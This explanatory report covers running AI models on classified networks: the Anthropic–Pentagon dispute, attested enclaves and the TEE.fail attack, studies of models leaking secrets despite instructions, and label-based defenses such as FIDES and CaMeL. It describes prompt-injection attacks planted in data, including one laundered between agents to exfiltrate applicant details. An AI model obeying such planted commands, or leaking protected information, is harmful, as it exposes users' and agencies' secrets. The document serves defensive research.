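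However, this kind of dependence does not involve sabotage. If Anthropic stopped selling to the Pentagon, or trained Claude to refuse new requests in ways that ordinary tests would reveal, the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The government replied that canceling its own contracts would not be enough, because Claude also reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products. That concern is sensible for software with several suppliers, but Michael did not mention it in his memorandum, and Judge Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict risky subcontractors.

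Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Joel Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. His argument is a good reason to refuse a contract with Anthropic but a weaker reason to treat the company as a security threat, especially since the company had no technical means of enforcing the limits he objects to.

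Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the sort of supply chain risk for which Congress allowed blacklisting (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority's reading is hard to confine to one company because leading developers routinely train refusals into their models, and many of them could therefore be said to manipulate a product's design. The Pentagon would then have wide discretion over whom to exclude.

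On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it, and says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. Other federal agencies may still use Claude.

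### What the contracts say about data

Contracts determine what a developer may do with the information its model handles, and most of these contracts are secret. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026) that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks but had given almost no details of the terms.

The best public source is more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The pages cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 to build prototypes, and later amendments. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that all four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision for exchanging data in both directions. Only one released contract, OpenAI's,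 concerns deployment on classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

A two-way exchange could include records that differ widely in sensitivity. Test scores and error reports help a developer improve its product and usually reveal little. Prompts and answers from a classified system are likely to be classified themselves, and a contract clause would not make it lawful to send them to an uncleared engineer. Even a count of errors by subject could be sensitive if it showed what analysts were asking about. A useful clause would specify which records may leave the network, who reviews them first and whether the developer may train on them.

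In Pentagon contracts, "data rights" usually means the government's rights to use and modify software and technical information. Under the standard rules, the government gets broad rights in software whose development it paid for and much narrower rights in software a company developed at its own expense. Developers generally train their main models with their own money, so they keep control of the weights. But *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, says the Pentagon also needs military AI systems that it can modify and upgrade, and describes its strategy for acquiring these rights as conflicted. An agency has to ask the developer for every repair unless it can modify the weights itself, which requires holding a working copy of the company's most valuable asset.

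The Pentagon has also tried to control the model's behavior by contract. In one released document, amendment P00003 to OpenAI's agreement, it asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper signed by both sides on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003, as Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says the released text was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is therefore unclear what OpenAI signed, but the Pentagon plainly wanted to influence a developer's training, because refusals trained into the weights are difficult to remove without retraining the model.

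### Protecting both secrets with encrypted processing

Contracts and clearances depend on people following the rules, while confidential computing uses hardware to limit what they can do. Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights and prompts in storage and in transit, but the processor has to decrypt them to compute with them, and an administrator could then copy them from the server's memory. Chips built for confidential computing keep this memory encrypted and let only one approved program, running in a protected area called an enclave, work with the decrypted contents.

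With remote attestation, the chip also signs a statement identifying the program it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check it before sending anything secret. On a classified network, this could work as follows.

1. The developer and the agency inspect the program that will run the model. Each computes its hash, *h*, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a key, *K*, and delivers the encrypted file. The host can store the file but cannot read it.
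3. The host starts the program in an enclave. The chip computes the hash of what it actually loaded, *h′*. The enclave creates a public key, *P*, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that never leaves the enclave and is the only way to unlock it.
4. The developer's key server sends a new random number, *r*. The chip replies with *h′*, *P* and *r*, signed with a secret key that is tied to that chip.
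5. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that *r* is the number it just sent (which prevents anyone from replaying an old reply) and that *h′* = *h*. If so, it locks *K* with *P* and sends it to the enclave.
6. The agency's software runs the same checks, then sends the analyst's question and the retrieved documents, also encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
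7. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the model, usually with a graphics chip that has similar protection. It encrypts the answer for the analyst. When the program stops, the keys disappear from memory and only the encrypted weights remain.

If everything works, the host's administrators can see neither the weights nor the questions, the agency cannot copy the weights, and the developer cannot read the questions. The agency can also check a hash of the weights to confirm that it is running the version it tested. Public sources do not make clear whether any agency uses this method for language models on classified networks.

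An air gap complicates step 5 because the classified network cannot reach a key server at the developer's headquarters. Someone has to install the server inside the classified network or bring the key in on tamper-resistant hardware. The parties must also agree on how long the key lasts. If the enclave has to request it again every month, the developer can switch off the model by refusing, which is the power Michael wrongly thought Anthropic had. If the key is permanent, the agency could keep running the model after the contract ends.

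Chip makers generally do not promise that this method will withstand physical tampering with the server, and on a classified network the agency or the host has the server in its own building. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 connected between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could use repeated patterns to work out secret keys, including some used to sign attestations. With a stolen signing key, an attacker could make an unprotected computer pass the checks in step 5, and the developer would send it the key to the weights.

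Other attacks need no physical access. Another user of the same server may learn about the enclave's contents from the timing of its operations or its pattern of memory use. Chip makers issue updates that fix some of the flaws that allow these attacks, but each update has to cross the air gap and may need new approval, so a classified system could run for a long time with a publicly known flaw.

Attestation also shows only which program is running. An approved program that writes every prompt to an unprotected log will still do so inside an enclave, and a poisoned model will behave the same there as anywhere else. Confidential computing is therefore a useful extra barrier against a host's curious or dishonest employees. It protects a developer much less against a government determined to copy the weights, and it cannot give a government confidence in a developer it distrusts.

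### The cost of keeping the developer out

A developer with less access to its model has fewer opportunities to tamper with it, but is also less able to repair it or notice misuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. On a classified network, Anthropic would have needed someone with access to report the refusals in terms its staff were cleared to receive.

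Misuse is even harder to detect from outside. According to Judge Lin, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation to a software supplier that supports the Pentagon. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or had moral or legal objections. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited the question as evidence of a hostile attitude. A developer that cannot see how people use its model has little choice but to ask, and this case may make other developers reluctant to do so.

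The table below compares the arrangements. Some entries are inferences from how such software normally works, because neither the companies nor the Pentagon has published the full designs.

| Arrangement | Who holds usable weights | Who can read prompts | Who can change the model's behavior | Who could notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov on a partner's platform | Anthropic and whoever runs the servers | The agency and the host's cleared staff | Anthropic, through a new version the Pentagon agrees to install | The agency and the host |
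| OpenAI's cloud deployment, as announced | OpenAI and possibly the cloud host | The agency and probably some cleared OpenAI staff | OpenAI, through new versions and its safety software | The agency and OpenAI |
| Open-weight model run by the agency | Anyone | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Commercial model in an enclave | The developer, unless someone breaks the hardware | The agency | The developer, through a new version the agency agrees to install | The agency |

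An open-weight model removes half of the custody problem, because its developer has published the weights and they are no longer secret. The agency can keep a version for as long as it likes, retrain it and run it without asking anyone. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the Pentagon now uses such models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron, alongside those of xAI, OpenAI and Google. Sankar argues that institutions should be able to switch models and keep control of the weights when necessary. Palantir has a commercial interest in this, since a company that hosts models gains bargaining power when its customers can swap one developer's model for another's. An agency that uses an open-weight model also takes on the developer's work of finding and fixing faults, and it may have to accept a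 less capable model.

An agency should decide when to install or replace whichever model it chooses, and should check the file's hash to confirm that nobody has changed it since testing. This prevents the developer from tampering with an installed model, but cleared developer staff could still examine faults at the agency's invitation. They would need a sanitized way to describe those faults to colleagues outside the network.

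Detecting the agency's own misuse of a model requires a reviewer who does not answer to the officials using it. Claude Gov's monitor already produced a risk score for each prompt. An inspector general's office with the right clearances could review such scores and the highest-risk prompts without giving the developer access to the network.

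## Keeping an AI agent's answers and messages within the recipient's clearance

An agency must control what a model writes and who receives it, as well as which model it runs. The permission filter on retrieval checks only the rights of the person asking, but an agent may also send email, edit shared files and pass work to other agents. The people who read the results may have lower clearances than the person the agent works for.

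Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance tells her agent to read two reports, one Secret and one Top Secret, and email a summary of the Secret one to a colleague with only a Secret clearance. The filter correctly gives the agent both reports, because she may read both. Without further safeguards, only the model's choice of what to include keeps the Top Secret report's contents out of the email.

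### Whether a model can keep a secret

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested this kind of discretion by putting a secret word such as "violin" in a model's system prompt, telling the model not to mention the word or hint at it, and asking for a short story on any subject. They then gave the same model two stories written with different secret words and asked which one went with "violin". A random guess would be right 50% of the time. Some models tend to pick whichever story comes first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. With 15 secret words, each model made 420 guesses.

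No story contained its secret word, but the guesser still picked the right story 78.1% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 was the writer, and between 70% and 80% of the time when the writer was Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and polishes a great lens. In a harder version, the guesser had 20 tries to name the word without being given options, and it succeeded with 14 of 30 stories by Opus. The guesser picked the right Opus story about 78% of the time whether or not Opus was told to keep the word secret.

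The secret still affected what GPT-5.4 wrote, in a way that misled the guesser. GPT-5.4 scored 41.9%, meaning the guesser did worse than a coin toss. Stories that revealed nothing would have produced a score near 50%, and a gap of eight points over 420 guesses is unlikely to be luck.

Holtzman and West then gave the models a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. The score fell to 25.0% for Opus and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, because the models wrote about things unlike the secret. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety miles an hour. A reader who noticed this could choose the story that seemed less like the secret and be right 75.0% of the time for Opus and 91.2% for GPT-5.4.

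In information theory, if a guesser is right with probability *p* and is equally accurate for both possible secrets, each guess gives 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information about the secret. The result is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and rises to 1 bit when the guesser is always right or always wrong. Accuracy of 78.1% gives 0.24 bits, 41.9% gives 0.02 and 8.8% gives 0.57. On this measure, the stronger instruction made GPT-5.4's stories about thirty times more revealing.

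The stronger instruction did make the secret harder to name from scratch. Across all seven models, the guesser named the word in 2 of 210 stories, compared with 45 of 210 under the milder instruction. So a foreign intelligence officer with no idea what a document is hiding would learn less from it, but one who had narrowed a landing site to two possibilities could learn more. He would need to know which way the model leans, which he could find out by running the same model on secrets of his own.

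Ordinary office writing probably reveals less than these stories do. The secrets were single words, and a story leaves a model free to choose its setting, characters and plot. A status report in a fixed format is more like an essay, and five-paragraph essays gave away the word only when Llama wrote them. Short jokes revealed nothing, since several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was.

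Newer releases have superseded Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so the exact scores are out of date. Newer models may still leak, because leakage rose with model size in two families. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights leaked nothing, while one with 70 billion scored 84%, and Google's Gemma models showed a similar rise. Holtzman and West suggest that a model has to use the secret in its calculations to avoid it, so the secret influences many small choices about what to write. This hypothesis would explain why stronger instructions changed the direction of the leak but did not stop it.

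### Teaching a model who may know what

Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested whether models could apply workplace rules about who may see which information. They invented a company with 45,233 employees and asked seven models for facts such as an employee's salary or marital status. Each prompt contained the requested record, five other employees' records and the access rules. The rules let employees see their own records, and someone else's only if they worked in human resources or supervised that person.

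The best model, xAI's Grok-2, handled 80.5% of requests correctly. It answered 95.5% of the legitimate ones but refused only 65.5% of the unauthorized ones. Llama 3.3 answered 97.5% of legitimate requests but refused just 24.1% of unauthorized ones. Testing it only on permitted questions would have missed this failure. No model responded correctly much more than half the time when users lied about who they were in wording that imitated the system prompt.

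All seven models, including Grok-2 and GPT-4o, are long out of date, and current ones would probably do much better. But the task was much easier than applying classification rules. The access policy fits in two sentences and the data came in neat rows, so an ordinary database could have enforced it without mistakes.

Some researchers have tried to train access rules into the model. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on 6,000 examples, each pairing a request with a role in an invented organization and the correct decision. In one set of tests, their most accurate classifier, which only decided whether to grant access, was right 90.0% of the time but granted 18.9% of the requests it should have denied. Models trained to write the answer or refusal themselves granted 24–34%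 of the requests they should have denied.

A yes-or-no decision is also crude, because a person may have a right to the outline but not the details. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) trained models to adjust the amount of detail to the reader. If a company earned $42.5 million, an executive gets the figure and an intern learns only that the company is profitable.

Researchers created business records with eight layers of sensitivity and defined four roles, from intern to executive. Each role could see everything the role below it could see, and more. The model received the whole record, the user's role and a question. During training it wrote several answers to each question, and a second model scored them. The training software then adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer scored well if its detail suited the role and lost points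 for every forbidden fact. Exact copies lost the most points, but paraphrases and rounded figures, such as "about forty million dollars", were also penalized.

The table below gives the share of answers that revealed at least one forbidden fact, for the business records and for clinical records that the researchers adapted in the same way.

| Method | Business records | Clinical records |
|---|---|---|
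| Qwen-2.5-14B with written rules only | 46.5% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, with a second pass by the same model to filter its answers | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen after training on example answers | 55.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen after training for graduated disclosure | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 with written rules only | 28.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with written rules only | 17.9% | 27.0% |

Training a small model with the scoring method worked better than giving instructions to much larger ones. It also made Qwen harder to fool. When users with the intern role falsely claimed a recent promotion or used similar tricks, the trained model leaked in at most 8 of 100 cases, compared with up to 73 for a model that had only the written rules. When GPT-5.1 filtered the untrained Qwen's answers to questions about the business records, the leak rate fell to 10.4%, so a strong filter is a reasonable alternative for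 an organization that can't retrain its model. GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large 3 both have newer versions, and a current model following written rules might do better than any of these.

A leak rate of 6.3% is still far too high for classified work. If each answer carried that risk independently, a user would have a more than 50% chance of seeing something forbidden within 11 answers. The average also includes executives, who may see everything, so the rate for the other roles must be higher. Srivastav and colleagues also note that they tested only nested roles and mostly invented records. Compartments are not nested, since an Iraq analyst and a Cuba analyst may have equal clearances but no right to read each other's files.

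Graduated disclosure also conflicts with the classification rules, however well the training works. Under the high-water mark rule, a vague summary of a Top Secret report is Top Secret until an authorized official lowers its label. A model that writes such a summary for someone with a Secret clearance is treating it as Secret without that official's approval.

The best argument for the method is that documents mix harmless and sensitive facts. Srivastav and colleagues point out that a filter that removes whole passages withholds both, and a model has to see the exact figure to write a safe generalization from it. Businesses may reasonably accept some leaks in exchange for more useful answers, but the classification system is deliberately designed to prevent leaks even when that makes answers less useful. On a classified network, this kind of training is better suited to deciding how much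 detail to give people who already have the necessary clearance but may not need all of it.

### No reading up and no writing down

Software outside the model can enforce a firmer rule. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) traces the main one to David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who in 1973 stated two conditions that prevent information from flowing to people without the clearance for it. Both conditions use the same comparison of labels that decides who may open a document. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments.

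- **No reading up.** A person or program may read a document only if the reader's label dominates the document's.
- **No writing down.** A person or program may write to a file or a recipient only if the destination's label dominates the writer's.

Officials already apply the reading rule to people. The writing rule is less familiar, because governments generally trust cleared officers not to discuss secrets with uncleared friends. Trusting a program in the same way is risky, because it could copy a Top Secret file into a Secret folder without its user noticing. When an agent writes, the relevant label is that of the material it has read so far, which may be lower than its user's clearance. If the user's clearance were used instead, an agent working for someone with a Top Secret clearance could never send a Secret memo.

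Suppose a planning agent has read Top Secret files in a compartment called HARBOR, and a logistics agent works entirely with Secret files. The logistics agent may send fuel figures to the planning agent, whose label dominates its own, but the planning agent can't send anything back, not even an acknowledgment. For example, if the planning agent asked how much jet fuel a particular airfield will have on June 3, the question would reveal where and when something is going to happen.

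The table shows how the writing rule applies to other pairs of agents.

| Sender's current label | Recipient's clearance | May the message go? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Top Secret, HARBOR | Yes | The recipient's label dominates |
| Top Secret, HARBOR | Secret | No | The recipient's level is too low |
| Top Secret, HARBOR | Top Secret | No | The recipient is not in HARBOR |
| Secret, Iraq | Secret, Cuba | No | Neither label dominates the other |
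| Secret, Iraq | Secret, Iraq and Cuba | Yes | The recipient has every compartment the sender has |

One solution for the planning agent is to copy the whole logistics database to the Top Secret side at regular intervals and search the copy. The rules allow the agent to read lower-classified data, and nobody on the Secret side sees what it searched for. Searching the original database would be less safe because its log would record the query.

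*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) applies these rules in a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Metere, a consultant, chose them because disclosure is the main danger in regulated work and because labels can be compared with simple arithmetic that neither users nor add-on software can override. He says the software has no official accreditation. Its labels also include releasability caveats, which can limit who else may receive a document, for example to a particular allied government. The definition of dominance doesn't cover these caveats, so software has to check them as well.

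*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* argues that the older models assume human users, fixed resources and clear boundaries, assumptions that don't reliably hold for agents. An agent may treat a message as an instruction and carry it out. The Bell-LaPadula rules let a Secret agent send text to a Top Secret one, which may then carry out a command that an adversary planted in the text. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model, which protects the integrity of data, has the opposite rules: no reading down and no writing up. Enforcing both sets of rules with the same levels would let agents communicate only with others at their own level. Designers avoid this by giving data a separate integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, alongside its classification.

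### How one file raises the label of everything after it

An agent's current label also follows the high-water mark rule, so it takes the highest level and all the compartments of its sources. The example below applies the rule to the analyst's two reports.

| Step | What the agent does | Label of its context | Can her Secret-cleared colleague receive its next message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the analyst's unclassified instructions | Unclassified | Yes |
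| 2 | Reads a Secret report on tanker traffic | Secret | Yes |
| 3 | Reads a Top Secret report on port defenses | Top Secret, HARBOR | No |
| 4 | Summarizes the tanker report | Top Secret, HARBOR | No |
| 5 | Saves a note that the analyst likes short summaries | Top Secret, HARBOR | No |

The colleague can't have the step 4 summary, even if it contains nothing from the Top Secret report. When the agent loads the step 5 note from memory the next morning, the new session begins at Top Secret before anyone has asked a question.

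This strictness is hard to avoid because a model uses its whole context to produce each word, and software can't reliably tell which parts affected the result. Holtzman and West's stories show that a secret can shape writing on an unrelated subject. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) mention a more permissive method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Software works out which messages influenced an answer, then has the model write it again with only those messages in its context. The second answer can then carry a lower label.

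Without some remedy, an agent's label tends to rise as it reads more files. If 5% of the files are Top Secret and the agent reads 20 at random, the chance that it ends the session at Top Secret is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 50 files it is 92%. Compartments make the problem worse, because each one added to the label excludes everyone who is not in it. Costa and colleagues show this by writing a label as a list of permitted readers. If users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text that combines them. An agent that reads many files for one analyst may therefore produce work that only she can read.

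The analyst can avoid this by having the agent finish the email before it opens the Top Secret report, or by using a separate session for each report. Both methods suit planned tasks, but not tasks where the agent finds out which files it needs as it works.

### Keeping highly classified text out of the context

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them as the data moves through a program. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that uses it to limit how far the label of the model's context rises. When a file would raise that label, the software stores the file separately under a name and shows the model only the name.

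1. The agent reads the Secret tanker report, and its context becomes Secret.
2. It requests the Top Secret report. The software stores the text as, say, *report_2*, with its label, and places only that name in the context.
3. The agent writes the tanker summary and asks to email it to the colleague. The software compares labels and allows the email, because the context is still Secret.
4. The analyst also wants a summary of the port defenses for an officer with HARBOR access. The agent asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarize *report_2*. The software stores the result as *summary_2* and labels it Top Secret, HARBOR.
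5. The agent asks to send *summary_2* to the officer. The software checks his clearance and inserts the text into the email as it goes out.

If the agent tried to send *summary_2* to the colleague instead, the software would refuse, regardless of what the model had written or what commands the report contained. FIDES's confidentiality rule requires that everyone who can read a channel have the right to read what goes into it. Its integrity rule allows actions with serious effects only when the decision to take them does not depend on untrusted text. Both rules assume that the model's weights contain no secrets, which is no longer true once someone trains it on classified data.

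Sometimes the agent must know what a file contains before deciding what to do. It can open the stored text, which raises the label of its context, or ask the isolated model a narrow question about it. FIDES can restrict the reply to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and record that form in the label. An administrator may then let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted file, since one bit is too small to contain a hostile command.

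That exception suits untrusted text better than secret text. A single yes or no can reveal a secret, such as whether an attack will happen tomorrow, and 20 such answers can pick out one possibility among a million. On a classified network, a one-bit answer from a Top Secret file should therefore stay Top Secret.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES controls the text an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent cancels a unit's leave after consulting a file, people who never see the file may guess its contents. Preventing such inferences completely would mean banning almost every visible action after an agent had read something secret, so the designers left this gap open.

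Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) isolates data more strictly than FIDES, which hides a file only when it would raise the label of the context. CaMeL's planning model never sees any of the data its tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's privileged model, which makes a plan from the user's request alone, and its quarantined model, which processes untrusted data without access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before each use of a tool. The data can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter follows but can't add a new step.

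Both teams were mainly trying to stop hostile commands in documents. The same methods can handle classification because they need only labels that software can compare and combine, and Secret, Top Secret and the compartments are already labels of that kind.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers may plant commands in the data. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack. The last column is the simple average of the four categories.

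| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Label checks halved the ordinary agent's success rate because one untrusted message could block many later actions. FIDES recovered only part of the loss. The checks stopped every attack, whereas 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. Switching to o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's success rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68% because o1 made fewer mistakes with the stored names, though both models are now old.

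How much the checks limit an agent also depends on the work. Agents can complete about 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks without reading the data before choosing their next step, but 44% of the banking tasks require reading the data first. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the checks are designed to prevent. Intelligence analysis is probably more like banking than office work in this respect, because analysts often decide what to look for next from what they have just read.

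*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with more recent models on 112 professional tasks, in which a lead agent divided the work among four specialists. Using CaMeL for each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Both have since had successors, and if the trend continues, the reduction should be smaller still for current models. CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so someone has to document the format of each tool's output in advance.

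None of these numbers measures how much performance an agent loses by keeping classification levels apart. Costa and colleagues checked confidentiality labels before the agent acted, but they hid data only when it was untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules about who could receive which data. An agent that handles only Secret files for people with Secret clearances would lose little or nothing to classification checks, because nothing it reads would raise its label. An agent that works across several compartments could lose more than these tests suggest.

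### Messages that lose their labels

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One searched a database, one sent notifications and a lead agent directed both. The researchers asked the lead agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details, and planted a command in the database to email the same details to an outside address.

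The database agent and the lead agent both kept the planted text away from their planning models, as CaMeL requires. The lead agent's program then copied the summary, which still contained the command, into its instructions to the notification agent. CaMeL treats an agent's instructions as trusted because they normally come from the user, so the notification agent's planning model read the command and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any system of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

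Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if any of their text came from a tool. The receiving agent's planning model can refer to the data by name but never sees it. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with multi-CaMeL. Compared with separate CaMeL agents, multi-CaMeL reduced the agents' success rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

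How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because in larger tests attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model.

Classification labels can disappear in the same way. FIDES normally treats the user's opening message as trusted and public. If a Top Secret agent pastes a summary into a request to another agent whose software treats the request as an ordinary user message, the summary loses its classification label. The second agent could then send it to someone with a Secret clearance, and its checks would not flag the message.

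To prevent this, the sending agent's software should attach the label of the sender's context to each message, separately from the text, so that the model can't alter it. The receiving software should check that the recipient's clearance dominates the label before any of the message enters the context, and then add the label to that context. Replies need the same treatment. Multi-CaMeL already keeps permissions and a record of where the data came from with each stored item. That is most of what such a system needs, although the researchers have not tested it with rules on who may receive what.

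Labels protect a message only if every agent that handles it runs software that enforces them, and an agency may buy agents from several companies. Before sending anything, an agent's host should therefore require remote attestation that the receiving system runs such software. The stricter version of Metere's software already requires attestation from the outside tools and services it connects to, and an agency could require it from every agent on a classified network.

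## Training a model on classified data

Label checks on documents and messages protect secrets only if the model's weights contain none. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a U.S. defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data, which could put secrets in the weights. Until then, the models had only read such data.

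### The Pentagon's plan

Technicians would place a copy of a commercial model in a data center accredited for classified work and train it there, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training data could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only rarely, and only with a clearance. Before using classified data, officials planned to train on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, and measure how well the models performed. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants, since both had recently signed agreements with the Pentagon.

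Because anyone may see the satellite images, a trial on them can test whether training improves a model, but not whether the model would reveal one unit's secrets to another. To test for such leaks, the Pentagon would have to plant invented secrets in the training data and then try to extract them from the model.

Neither outlet reported who would own the trained copy. Because the copy would combine the company's weights with classified government information, the company could not take it back to its own offices, and the Pentagon could not treat it as an ordinary government file.

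The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether this training has begun. The closest thing to evidence is the disputed OpenAI contract document that Biddle obtained, which lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's tasks. The same heading appears in the February 27 update covering classified networks, but officials blacked out all the text beneath it. Refinement may well mean further training, though the legible text does not show what data OpenAI would use. For unclassified work, Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, will not use the military's data to train its models.

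### What training could add to retrieval

Retrieval gives a model facts, but it may not teach the model how to interpret them. In *SecureLLM* (2024), Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues argue that a system cannot accurately retrieve documents about something it does not understand at all, such as a new technology. Their example is a database whose layout is itself secret. A model that has never seen the table names cannot write a query to search the tables. Arnold worked for the U.S. Space Force, and the Air Force helped fund the project.

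*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that retrieval alone may not change a model's writing style or teach it specialized vocabulary, and it treats training and retrieval as complementary. According to Engadget, a model trained on classified records could give better answers about situations that resemble past events the public never learned of.

The case for training is probably strongest for skills that are hard to explain in a prompt, such as recognizing a vehicle in a radar image. It is weakest for facts that change. Software can index a report with a new count of warships within minutes, but a trained model would still have the old count until engineers retrained it.

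An agency also has to repeat the training whenever it changes models, because an add-on trained for one model does not fit its successor. According to Vincent, Emil Michael has said that the leading AI company changes every month, "maybe every week". An agency that wants the best model would therefore have to keep its classified training data ready and pay for training repeatedly.

The main objection concerns need-to-know. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the chief risk was that a model used by the whole department could give people information they had no clearance to see. He was less concerned about secrets reaching the public, since the military would keep the trained models to itself. With a single shared model, "compartmentalization goes out the window", Brian Raymond told German, and any analyst could ask for the real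 names of an agency's informants.

Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, who studies defense technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told German that a model given enough information "knows too much" and one given too little cannot do its job. Giving each unit its own model would largely answer Mehta's objection but not Harding's, because each model would have less to learn from.

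### How much a model memorizes

These objections matter only if users can extract training text from a model. A model has memorized a piece of training text if someone can extract it, and researchers measure memorization in several ways.

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized training data by planting a canary, a random phrase that appears nowhere else, in the data. After training, they compare how likely the model is to produce the canary and other phrases of the same length. If a fraction *f* of those phrases are more likely than the canary, the canary's score is *s* = −log₂ *f*. A canary that the model has not memorized should score about 1, since roughly half of the other phrases would be more likely.

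Segal and colleagues chose a different phrase of seven random words, called a canary, for each of several topics and planted it 30 times in the documents on that topic. They then trained one model on all the documents. The median canary scored 14.47 in a collection of recipes and 28.03 in a collection of film reviews. A score of 28.03 means that only about one phrase in 270 million was more likely than the canary.

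Researchers can also try to extract the text itself by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it continues word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. Alabdulkareem and colleagues point out that extraction worked even for information found in a single document, and that the problem worsened as models grew.

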